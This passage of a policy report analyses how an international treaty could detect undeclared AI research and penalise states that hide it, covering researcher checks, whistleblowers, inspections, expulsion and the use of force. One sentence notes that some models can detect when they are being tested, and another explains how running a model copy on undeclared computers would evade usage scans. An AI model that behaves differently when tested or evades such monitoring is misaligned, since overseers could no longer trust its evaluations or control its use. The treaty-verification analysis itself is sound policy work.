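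Inspectors established most of this through records and access, both of which depended on a government that wanted to be believed. Some margin of error remained. South Africa's openness about one kind of weapon was also poor evidence of openness about another, because it was much less open about Project Coast, its secret chemical and biological programme. Details of that programme emerged largely through the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission and a criminal trial.

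In Libya and Syria, a change of government made fuller disclosure possible. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, but it kept back a stock of filled shells. The rebels who overthrew him found the shells in 2011, and the new government declared them.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the convention in 2013. Inspectors' samples then showed traces of chemicals that the declaration did not explain, and President Bashar al-Assad's government amended it repeatedly without resolving the doubts. Inspectors gained much wider access after Assad fell in December 2024, and by September 2026 Syria had begun destroying the remnants of his arsenal, according to UNN. But the new authorities did not run the old programme, and some of its records and staff are gone, so they could declare everything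 they know about and still leave something out.

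## Looking for AI research that a state has not declared

A hidden AI laboratory would leave inspectors much less to find than a hidden weapons plant. Uranium particles lasted more than fifteen years at sites in Iran that the government had apparently tried to clean, and foreign suppliers kept copies of Iraq's purchase records. An AI experiment uses electricity and produces files, and once somebody deletes the files, the chips look the same as they did before the experiment.

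AI research can also require little equipment. About half of the innovations that Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, and researchers could confirm that the result was identical without training a whole model. Some of these tests did need many chips for a short time. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the power use of one H100 to that of an average home, so a cluster of eight uses about as much as eight homes. As of 2026, Scher still knew of no reliable way to find every such cluster in the world.

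An engineer can carry a new training method across a border in memory or as a few lines of code, so a state could copy it without importing anything that customs officers could notice. The research need not look unusual either, because the same chips can run experiments one day and a chatbot the next. Software that measures power use and memory traffic can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one. But a forbidden experiment may put the same load on the chips as a permitted one, and Scher warns that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way.

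Researchers have to test their ideas at a larger scale before they can rely on them, which makes a programme easier to find as it grows. If the trend that Barnett measured continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which use as much power as a thousand homes. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing a state secretly building a frontier model, but they would probably miss five people still looking for a way to make one cheaply. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice most large efforts, but concede that a few researchers working on an alternative to machine learning might need only ordinary hardware.

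### Checks on researchers under Article IX

Article IX of MIRI's agreement deals with hidden research. It first requires each state to make a national agency responsible for keeping in touch with people working close to restricted topics and explaining the limits to them, imposing penalties that deter forbidden work, and running the secure channel for accidental discoveries.

The CTB's Research Controls division then develops international checks, and the article lists three options. American and Chinese officials could interview people who once worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. The division could monitor these people's employment. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The division would report its findings to the Executive Council and keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

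All three checks are optional, and the article has no rule for a scientist who refuses an interview. The September 2025 version, *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It, assigned the interviews to the international agency and also included monitoring of researchers' "whereabouts", which the November text drops. In his 2025 talk, Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's "weak points" and described the methods as a "kitchen sink approach".

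Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. The centre paid for projects, so the scientists had a reason to stay in touch. An AI treaty that stopped frontier research could put thousands of well-informed people out of work. Grants for permitted research might reveal more about what they were doing than a register of their employers would.

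### Pooling intelligence and inspecting suspected sites

Under Article X, the CTB would rely on states for intelligence and have no spies of its own. States watch each other with satellites, intercepted communications and other "national technical means", and the CTB's Information Consolidation division collects what they share. Baker and colleagues also prefer to leave intelligence work to states, which have spent decades building the necessary services. An international agency with permission to spy would expose states to new risks. But a government that discovers a hidden laboratory may keep the discovery secret to protect its source.

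Each party also promises not to interfere with the others' national technical means and not to deliberately hide evidence from them. Scher and colleagues borrowed this wording from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Uppsala University (2026) says a multilateral AI treaty that left such monitoring unobstructed would be novel, though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force, contains a similar promise. The promise is harder to apply to software than to missiles because companies routinely encrypt their data, so the parties would have to agree on when encryption counts as hiding evidence.

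Article X protects whistleblowers much better than Miotti's draft. It covers employees, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk. Whistleblowers can report anonymously to the CTB, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. States must offer them and their families asylum or similar protection, and a state that mistreats them violates the treaty.

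Another clause in the same article may undo much of this protection, because it requires the CTB to pass everything on to the United States and China, with no exception for whistleblowers' reports. A Chinese or American scientist who told the CTB about a secret project in their own country would in effect be telling their own government. The CTB has to protect the scientist's identity, but the contents of the report may reveal it. The CTB should be able to withhold such a report from the government it concerns.

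The last part of Article X sets out challenge inspections. Suppose American intelligence officers suspect that a warehouse in another member state holds an undeclared laboratory. The US government submits its evidence to the Executive Council, which can ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. If the Council approves an inspection, the host must open the warehouse within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from a party to the treaty may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the United States and the host must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

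A state couldn't empty a data centre unnoticed in twenty-four hours, but it could delete files, and searching vehicles won't reveal a method that an engineer has memorised. The American and Chinese vetoes are a bigger obstacle. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. Scher notes that no state has ever requested one, even under that more favourable rule. A government that asked for an inspection and found nothing would embarrass itself and might expose an informant.

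The November text also departs from the usual practice in multilateral treaties. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases but only 53 per cent of the multilateral ones, where international bodies handled the rest. Challenge inspections were concentrated among those bodies, which also tended to receive broader access. The September draft, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, fits this pattern better because it had the agency's own officials carry out the inspections.

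### What each kind of evidence could reveal

Interviews can reveal things people did not mean to disclose. For instance, a scientist who claims to have moved into medical software should be able to describe a normal working week. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting questions to a narrow, agreed range so that inspectors do not learn unrelated secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews as highly feasible within a year and recommends holding them in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety.

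MIRI's text instead allows the researcher's own government to oversee the interview. This could protect the researcher from bullying, but few people will reveal a state secret in front of an official. In January 2003 Hans Blix reported that the Iraqis his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present.

Lie detectors would not solve the problem. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Suppose 20 of 10,000 researchers work on a secret programme, and a test flags 80 per cent of liars but also 10 per cent of honest people. It would flag 16 guilty researchers and 998 innocent ones, so about one in 63 of those flagged would be guilty.

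Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. A whistleblower can explain what a project is for, which a satellite picture can't show. But this depends on someone inside objecting to the project, and a government can choose loyal staff. Money might persuade a few more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret government laboratory might produce no fine to share, so a treaty would need a separate fund for rewards. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of their text because governments might see them as payments for citizens to defect.

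Intelligence services can work without the suspected state's cooperation. Besides recruiting informants, they can look for unusual hiring or payments for rented chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with small services could rely on those of stronger states, but these countries would then have trouble telling an accurate report from a politically convenient one. For example, the false account of mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq came from a single informant.

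Publication patterns have exposed a secret programme before. From 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others in the United States held back papers that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin about it. A similar absence of AI papers would be much weaker evidence of a secret programme. Companies already keep many of their methods secret, and MIRI's agreement would forbid everyone to publish Banned Research, so law-abiding scientists would stop publishing on it too. Monitoring journals would mainly catch people who broke the rules openly.

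Unexplained computing use is the best physical evidence of undeclared AI research. Away from declared sites, inspectors can look for chips that left a factory but never appeared on a register, or for a building that uses far more electricity than its business needs. These signs can help inspectors find a cluster of 1,000 H100s, but are nearly useless for finding a cluster of eight.

A small hidden team might also reveal itself when it tried to use its results. It would need more chips to train a large model, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors checking the code of declared runs could then notice an unreported method, and Scher considers this check especially valuable. Inspectors could also look for a model that performed much better than its compute and known methods could explain. But developers cannot yet predict a model's abilities accurately, and some models can detect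 when they are being tested, so a surprising score would justify questions rather than an accusation. Neither check works if a state has a secret data centre large enough for the whole job. Scher regards this as the hardest problem.

### Whether there are few enough people to watch

Interviews and employment checks are practical only if few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors listed for six models, then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for their staff to be counted this way. The most important group may be far smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Broader definitions could include the roughly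 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or the roughly one million who work for the main chip and hardware companies.

These figures are good evidence that few people could direct a very large training run, but weaker evidence about who might have the next important idea. Tri Dao was a doctoral student when he helped invent FlashAttention, so he would not have been on a list of senior company staff. A government with several years to prepare could also train specialists unknown to any foreign agency.

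Tracking known researchers would therefore work best against a programme that a government put together in a hurry. If thirty specialists in large-scale training left their companies within a few months and none could describe a new job, inspectors would have good reason to ask questions. A single departure would mean little, since officials would have 1,000 moves to explain each year if a fifth of the 5,000 changed jobs annually.

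### When AI systems do the research

People become a weaker sign of undeclared research as AI systems take over their work. Scher acknowledged this limitation in his 2025 talk. Frontier companies are already trying to automate their engineers' and researchers' work. In his 2026 paper, Scher writes that people remain important to this work, but he expects the balance to shift substantially toward AI systems within several years. He thinks AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect.

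It is hard to tell how much AI's help with research would benefit a hidden programme. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in research at Anthropic to AI, but faster research at a large company does not show how many people a secret laboratory could do without. A shortage of chips could also hold such a laboratory back, because AI systems might propose more ideas than a small cluster could test. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how severe this limit would be.

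A secret programme today would still need skilled people, but it would need fewer as AI systems took over more of the work, and that alone would make it harder to find. Suppose each person in the programme independently has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reveals it is 87 per cent. The chance falls to 33 per cent with 20 people and to 10 per cent with five.

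If AI systems did nearly all the research, inspectors would need to know what people were using the systems for. Many AI companies already scan their models' conversations for forbidden uses, such as help with biological weapons. Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list, but would find it very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the scan covered everything. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so someone could avoid the scan by running a copy on an undeclared computer. But monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

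A treaty could also try to prevent developers from building models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. Such a rule would not affect models already trained, and testers cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

### The objection to monitoring scientists

Article IX would put people under observation because of what they know, even if nobody suspected them. A researcher who left a closed laboratory to teach mathematics could face questions from American and Chinese officials and checks on every new job, perhaps for decades. Scher lists 28 possible measures and warns that some may prove undesirable. Some go much further than Article IX, including monitoring software on work computers, secure offices without personal devices, and sting operations. A false suspicion could end a career, and a government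 that already persecuted its critics could cite the treaty as a reason to keep files on scientists.

Scher and colleagues argue generally that a privately controlled ASI would be the greater threat to freedom. They also reply that they intend the checks on researchers to be non-invasive, and point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. In his talk, Scher compared possible limits on researchers' movements with the measures that stop intelligence and military staff from defecting.

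These comparisons are weak. Intelligence officers accept restrictions when they take the job, but university researchers have not agreed to anything similar. A government that already watches many people could watch researchers too, but that does not justify doing so. Scher's 2026 paper is more cautious and lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance as major risks. It favours automated checks that send only doubtful cases to a human reviewer, and suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

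American courts might also object. Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would count as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Their analysis covers free speech, administrative law and due process. Searches of researchers' homes and devices would raise a separate question under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

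A secure channel for whistleblowers is among the most useful methods, and it is also one of the least intrusive because it does not require a file on anyone. A treaty should begin with that channel and with checks on chips. It could then allow compulsory interviews or tracking only when officials have specific evidence about a person and a judge agrees. Inspectors would miss some unguarded remarks, but they would question far fewer innocent people.

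### What five empty searches would prove

Suppose other governments think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a hidden research programme. Inspectors make five independent checks, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding a programme if one exists and no chance of a false alarm. All five find nothing.

Among 100 such states, 20 would have a programme. The chance that all five checks miss a programme is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.17, so about 3.4 of the 20 programmes would go undetected. The 80 states without a programme would also pass every check, making about 83.4 states that pass. A state that passes all five checks therefore has about a 4 per cent chance of having a programme, down from 20 per cent before the checks.

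That result assumes that the checks could detect any programme. Suppose instead that none of the five checks can detect ten of the 20 programmes, perhaps because these involve a few loyal people and very little hardware. Those ten escape, as do about 1.7 of the other ten. About 91.7 states pass, of which 11.7 have a programme, so the chance that a state that passes has a programme is still about 13 per cent. More checks of the same kinds would reduce it only slightly. Even an unlimited number would leave the ten undetectable programmes among the 90 states that passed, so the chance would never fall below 11 per cent.

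In general, if *p* is the starting chance, *h* the share of programmes beyond every check, *d* the chance that one check finds a detectable programme, and *n* the number of checks, then the chance that a programme escapes is

*m* = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

and the chance that a state which has passed every check still has a programme is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

| Starting chance | Share of programmes beyond every check | Chance after five empty checks | Chance after unlimited empty checks |
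|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 4% | 0% |
| 20% | A tenth | 6% | 2% |
| 20% | Half | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | None | 14% | 0% |
| 50% | Half | 37% | 33% |

The checks should also be independent of one another. If all five depended on the same employees being willing to talk, they might succeed or fail together and be worth no more than one check. Finding nothing would then lower the chance of an undeclared programme only from 20 per cent to about 15, even if every programme were detectable. Five checks that cannot detect a tenth of programmes also give more assurance than any number of checks that cannot detect half. Inspectors would therefore gain more from a new kind of evidence than from repeating an old one.

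Nobody can measure that share directly, because undiscovered programmes do not appear in any count. The receiving body therefore could not honestly certify that a declaration was complete. It could report that it had found no sign of undeclared work, and state which kinds of programme its checks would probably have found. For example, it might be confident that a state had no undeclared cluster above 1,000 H100s and moderately confident about clusters of 100, but give no opinion on a team with eight chips.

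## Penalties for failing to report, including loss of membership

Inspectors will rarely be certain that a state has hidden research, but sometimes the evidence will be clear. If they found Northlake's unreported run in the second city and learned that the government had known all along, the other parties would have to decide how to penalize that government.

If a state fails to report, the other members could take away its vote in the bodies that run the treaty. They could withhold the benefits of membership, such as shared research or the right to buy AI chips, or expel it. They could also impose sanctions, which restrict trade, money or travel well beyond AI. As a last resort, some members might attack its data centres. A state that loses its vote must still submit declarations, but an expelled state normally has no further obligations under the treaty.

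### No expulsion clause in the drafts

Neither Miotti's draft nor the September 2025 version of MIRI's agreement on the If Anyone Builds It website has a clause for expelling a state, for unreported research or any other reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for Miotti's draft, does let its parties suspend a member's rights.

Under Article XII of Miotti's draft, states that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or choose another peaceful method, such as mediation or a court. No one has authority to decide that a state broke its promises unless both sides agree to submit the dispute for a ruling. The parties are supposed to negotiate an agency later to ensure that they enforce the treaty effectively, but the draft gives it no penalties to use. A government that left a data centre off its hardware report would therefore face little more than a dispute with other parties,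 unless the UN Security Council chose to act.

Carayannis and Draper would send breaches of their peace treaty to the United Nations, and they describe the treaty as enforceable under Article 2 of the UN Charter. That article mostly sets out principles, including the ban on using force. The Security Council, where five states have a veto, has the power to impose sanctions under a later chapter of the Charter. Carayannis and Draper quote no penalty from their separate convention on AI weapons, and their summary of Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's "Benevolent AGI Treaty" mentions none.

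| Proposal | Loss of vote | Loss of benefits | Expulsion | Sanctions | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No clause | No clause | No clause | Only if the Security Council acts | Only if the Security Council acts |
| MIRI, September 2025 | No clause | Extra restrictions, surrender of AI hardware | No clause | The Executive Council can call for them | A single party may act |
| Nash | No clause | Research is open only to parties | No clause | No clause | No clause |

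Under Forethought's treaty, a country outside the project loses its share of the profits if it cannot show that it has kept to the training limit.

### From a question to a military strike

MIRI's September text has the fullest set of penalties. Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of a violation writes to that state and sends copies to the agency's Director-General and Executive Council. If the state's explanation doesn't settle the matter, the party that raised it can ask the Council to intervene. The Council may request a challenge inspection, have the agency's staff compile documents, or hold closed technical meetings. It then decides whether there was a violation.

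If the Council finds a violation, it can reprimand the state, impose extra monitoring or restrictions on the state's AI work, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include military force.

The article sets no standard of proof for this decision, and it does not stop the accused state from voting if it has a seat. A finding needs only a majority, but the text does not make clear whether that means a majority of those voting. If it does, six states could find another state in breach, because ten of the Council's 15 members make a quorum. The five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto here, which makes a finding against a great power possible but also makes a great power less likely to join.

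The November version by Scher and colleagues still includes sanctions, visa bans and the disruption of ASI projects. But its Executive Council has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so a finding against either would apparently need that country's consent. The penalties would then work mainly against other countries.

If Anyone Builds It covers the use of force in a separate article, *Article XII*, and requires less agreement for it than for a reprimand. Any single party may take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is conducting, or is about to conduct, activities aimed at building ASI in violation of the main articles. The target need not belong to the treaty. The actions may include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware, but they must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency,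 the acting state must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, freezing assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

The acting state must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and can penalise the attacker if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. Requiring a Council vote before an attack would be more sensible, at least where there is time for one, because nobody can reverse a mistaken strike.

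A failure to report could lead to force under this article. If Northlake's government did not report a run by the company's small team, the outcome would depend on whether the agreement presumes an attempt to build ASI only after a breach of the ban on large runs or also after a failure to report a smaller one. The treaty should limit the presumption to breaches of the ban. Otherwise, a late form from a university could give another state a legal argument for an attack.

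The agreement also requires states to punish individuals who do forbidden research, and a note to the draft suggests the parties might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity. Such penalties would put pressure on the people who choose to hide a project. If Northlake had deceived its own ministry, prosecuting its managers would make more sense than punishing a government whose main fault was poor supervision.

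### Leaving the treaty

A state that expects a penalty can often avoid it by leaving the treaty. The exit clause in both drafts is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state may withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and Miotti's draft requires six. A state that withdraws keeps all its chips, so Northlake could exceed the draft's compute limit within a day of the six months ending.

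MIRI's version makes leaving much harder. Under Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a state must give 12 months' notice and use that time to help the agency make sure the state can't build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or disable every sizeable chip cluster and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it can still be the target of Protective Actions.

If obeyed, this clause would stop a state from using the treaty to build up its industry and then withdrawing. But the duty to disarm applies to a government that has just decided the treaty endangers its supreme interests. Such a government might well refuse, and the only threat left would be force. The clause might also keep cautious states from joining, since ratifying would commit them to surrender an industry if they later withdrew.

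### Nash's treaty and the value of membership

Expulsion hurts a state only if it values membership. *Advancing Intelligence and Global Society*, a note Nash wrote as a law student at the University of Kentucky, proposes a treaty designed around this point. An international body of scientists and other experts, from inside and outside government, would conduct joint research, with the results "available only to parties to the treaty". The body would also develop best practices and advise on controversial projects case by case. A UN body would oversee the arrangement.

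Nash argues that states obey international law mostly when it serves their interests, and that a shared danger is not enough to make them comply. She cites President Trump's 2017 decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. Membership should therefore bring tangible gains, as it does in the World Trade Organization, whose members get better access to each other's markets. It should also improve a state's reputation, because other governments may offer more generous terms to a state that keeps its word.

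Nash does not include an expulsion clause, but one would have some effect under her design because a state outside the treaty would lose access to new joint research and to the experts who produced it. She hopes that well-known specialists would take part and make the body more attractive.

However, losing membership would probably do little harm to the states with the most research to hide. A small country with no frontier laboratory would gain a great deal from shared research, but the United States and China would contribute more than they received, and their companies might already know most of what the body discovered. An expelled state would also keep what it had learned as a member.

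Withholding safety research could also hurt the remaining parties. If the shared body found a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its developers, those parties would want an expelled state to use it, because an accident there could harm everyone. A treaty should therefore withhold benefits such as computing time, funding and research that makes AI more capable, while keeping safety findings available to all.

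Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, describe a larger benefit. Countries would invest together, as they did in the International Space Station, in the world's first and only AGI, which a special UN agency would manage. Exclusion from that project would be a far harsher penalty than losing access to a research programme. But the threat would work only while no state believed it could build its own AGI.

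Access to chips is a stronger incentive than access to papers. Under MIRI's September text, exporters must normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to a state outside the agreement. They would also need the agency's authorisation to sell it other chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which are found in most phones and computers. Losing membership would therefore damage a country's entire economy, at least if it imports its chips. The agency may also refuse chip-making equipment to a member that seems likely to leave, so a country could lose some access before it leaves.

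The threat of expulsion is weaker against countries important to the supply chain. If the parties expelled a major chip producer, they would lose both its products and the right to monitor its factories.

### How suspension and withdrawal have worked

Since the IAEA was founded in 1957, its General Conference has been able to suspend the rights of a member that has "persistently violated" the agency's statute or an agreement under it. Suspension requires a two-thirds majority and a recommendation from the Board of Governors. A member that falls two years behind with its dues can also lose its vote. The agency reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran, its three best-known cases of undeclared nuclear work, to the Security Council but never suspended them.

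The IAEA's board imposed a milder penalty on North Korea on 10 June 1994, cutting off technical assistance, except for medical projects, because the country was obstructing inspections. North Korea responded three days later by giving up its membership. The IAEA maintained that its inspection agreement with North Korea remained binding because it depended on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not on membership. North Korea disagreed, but after a deal with the United States that October, it let inspectors monitor a freeze on its plutonium plants.

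Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself had more serious effects. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the decision one day before it took effect. In January 2003, shortly after expelling the inspectors, it revived the old notice and claimed to need only one more day. The other parties never agreed on whether this was valid. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear device. A long notice period is therefore of little use if a state can suspend it and resume later, so an AI treaty should require any new withdrawal to begin the full period again.

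Syria's case is the closest precedent for a state losing rights over an incomplete declaration. In July 2020 the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites used in attacks on the town of Ltamenah, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office.

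This didn't produce a full declaration. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) cites a Security Council briefing from July 2023, more than two years after the vote, at which the UN's top disarmament official called the declaration still inaccurate and incomplete. Assad's government had little use for a vote in The Hague and much to lose by admitting to further chemical attacks. But Syria remained bound by the convention, so when his government fell, inspectors could return under the existing rules and nobody had to persuade the new authorities to rejoin.

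The members could not have gone further and expelled Syria, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids depriving any party of its membership. Its negotiators evidently thought it better to keep a violator in the treaty than to expel it.

Inspectors can lose access to a country's sites even if the country is not expelled, as happened in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, and in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps towards wider inspections. UN sanctions came back into force later that month. In November the board passed another resolution against Iran, which then declared the Cairo agreement void. The dispute was still unresolved a year later.

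Those sanctions returned through an unusual procedure, often called snapback, which could be useful in an AI treaty. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, any remaining party could report serious non-compliance to the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. Russia and China rejected its legality but could not stop it.

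An AI treaty could use the same method for smaller penalties. For example, a state that missed a deadline for correcting its declaration could automatically lose the right to import AI chips, unless a majority voted to give it more time. Nobody would then have to build a coalition against a powerful government. But one accuser could start the process in bad faith, so the treaty should also require a preliminary finding by the receiving body's technical staff.

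### The objection to expulsion

The main argument against expulsion is that it rewards a state that did not want to report its research by releasing it from the duty to do so. Other governments would also know less about the country they feared most, because inspectors would lose their right to enter, the receiving body would get no more registers of data centres, and scientists who revealed a secret project might lose the treaty's protection.

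Loss of membership similarly weakened human rights protection in Russia. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. People there can no longer complain to the European Court of Human Rights about anything the government has done since September 2022.

Even a false declaration gives inspectors something specific to test, as North Korea's did in 1992. Supporters of expulsion can reply, with some justification, that a cheating government's reports are worth little. If it has hidden one data centre, its declarations about the others may only make it look honest.

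Under a treaty on AI research, a dishonest member would receive reports on other countries' methods, use them in its secret project and share nothing in return. The other parties should be able to stop this quickly. They can do so without expelling the state, by suspending its right to receive information, its vote and its access to shared computing. Its duty to report and the inspectors' right of entry would continue.

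A treaty could also include duties that outlast membership. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state remains responsible for breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand its return if the buyer's safeguards agreement ended. Chip exporters could put similar terms in their contracts. After a state left, monitoring could continue for every chip it had bought as a member. A hostile government might ignore these terms, but companies that wanted spare parts, software updates and new chips would have a reason to honour them.

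The threat of expulsion might be useful even if carrying it out would be a mistake, but only if governments believe it. They would probably doubt it, having seen Syria, Iran and North Korea remain members or leave when they chose to.

### When losing membership would deter a state

Suppose that hiding a project would gain a state *G*, that membership is worth *M* to it, and that the chance of discovery over the whole life of the project is *p*. If discovery always leads to expulsion and the state keeps its gain anyway, hiding is worth *G* − *pM* more than reporting. The threat of expulsion therefore deters the state only when

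*pM* > *G*.

If membership is worth 10 units to a member and the chance of discovery is 0.3, the threat of expulsion deters it from failing to report when it would gain less than 3 units by doing so. The units are arbitrary, since nobody can measure the value of membership in a treaty that doesn't exist, but the calculation shows that deterrence depends on the value of membership, the chance of discovery and the gain from not reporting.

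| Assumption, with *M* = 10 and *p* = 0.3 | Condition for deterrence | Gains deterred |
|---|---|---|
| The state keeps its gain when caught | *G* < *pM* | Below 3 |
| Discovery also wipes out the gain | *G* < *pM* / (1 − *p*) | Below 4.3 |
| Only half of discoveries lead to expulsion | *G* < 0.5*pM* | Below 1.5 |
| Honest states have a 5 per cent chance of wrongful expulsion | *G* < (*p* − 0.05)*M* | Below 2.5 |
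| Sanctions worth 20 accompany expulsion | *G* < *p*(*M* + 20) | Below 9 |

It helps to remove what a violator gained by not reporting, so inspectors who find a hidden model should report it and also try to have it deleted or placed under guard. This is difficult with AI because someone may have kept a copy.

If only half of discovered violations lead to expulsion, deterrence falls by half. A treaty with strong penalties that require a unanimous vote may therefore deter less than one with moderate penalties that apply automatically. Wrongful expulsions, a realistic concern given Iraq's experience, also reduce deterrence, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

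Temporary suspension is a much weaker deterrent than expulsion on these figures. If membership's value of 10 units is spread evenly over ten years, a state loses only 2 units in a two-year suspension, and the threat deters it from failing to report only when it would gain less than 0.6 units. Suspension therefore needs to last until the state corrects its declaration, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

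The chance of discovery also depends on what the state decides to hide. Five independent checks, each with a 30 per cent chance of detection, would raise *p* to 0.83 for a detectable programme, and expulsion would then deter gains of up to about 8.3. But a government that planned to cheat would choose a project that the checks could not detect. For that project *p* is close to zero, so any penalty would have almost no deterrent effect.

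### A prize larger than any penalty

The calculation assumes that the gain from cheating is roughly equal to the value of membership, but the gain might be far larger. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy write that an AGI could give a state bent on global influence a "potentially incalculable advantage". Carayannis and Draper cite the worry that the first state to build one could lock in its economic or military supremacy by preventing anyone else from building another.

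Suppose such a lead is worth 1,000 on the same scale and a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of achieving it. The expected gain is 10, more than three times the largest gain that expulsion would deter with *M* = 10 and *p* = 0.3. The state would break even with a 0.3 per cent chance of success. If the chance were 10 per cent, membership would have to be worth more than 333 to deter the state.

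Losing membership would also mean little to a state whose unreported project had let it dominate the world. The penalty therefore has to come before the project succeeds, which makes early detection more valuable than severe punishment afterwards.

A treaty that stops AI development could even increase the reward for continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead in an open race may therefore be short. If everyone else had stopped, a hidden project would have no competitors, and its lead could last until someone discovered the project. The states most able to run such a project are also the hardest to punish.

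Penalties have to deter leaders who believe that the first AGI would bring lasting supremacy, whether or not they are right. That outcome is far from certain, because rivals might steal the model or build their own within months, and a government might struggle to turn a capable model into military or economic power.

Believing that the research is dangerous can also reduce the expected gain. If the leaders in the example thought that their project had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster as bad for them as supremacy would be good, the expected gain of 10 would fall to zero. Scher and colleagues weigh the risk of extinction similarly. A government that agreed with them would want to stop its own laboratories as well as its rivals', so convincing evidence of danger would do more to discourage violations than the threat of expulsion.

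Some governments would hide a project mainly because they feared a rival was hiding one. Better inspections would weaken that motive by reassuring each government about its rival, and would also make its own cheating riskier. Harsher penalties would make cheating riskier without providing that reassurance.

### The dangers of using force

When losing membership and facing sanctions would not outweigh what a state could gain by breaking the treaty, force may seem the only sufficient penalty. MIRI's drafters accept this reasoning. A note to their September text calls a single ASI built outside the treaty "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". If that is right, a limited strike on a data centre would be the lesser evil, but a government that doubted the comparison would see the strike as an ordinary act of war.

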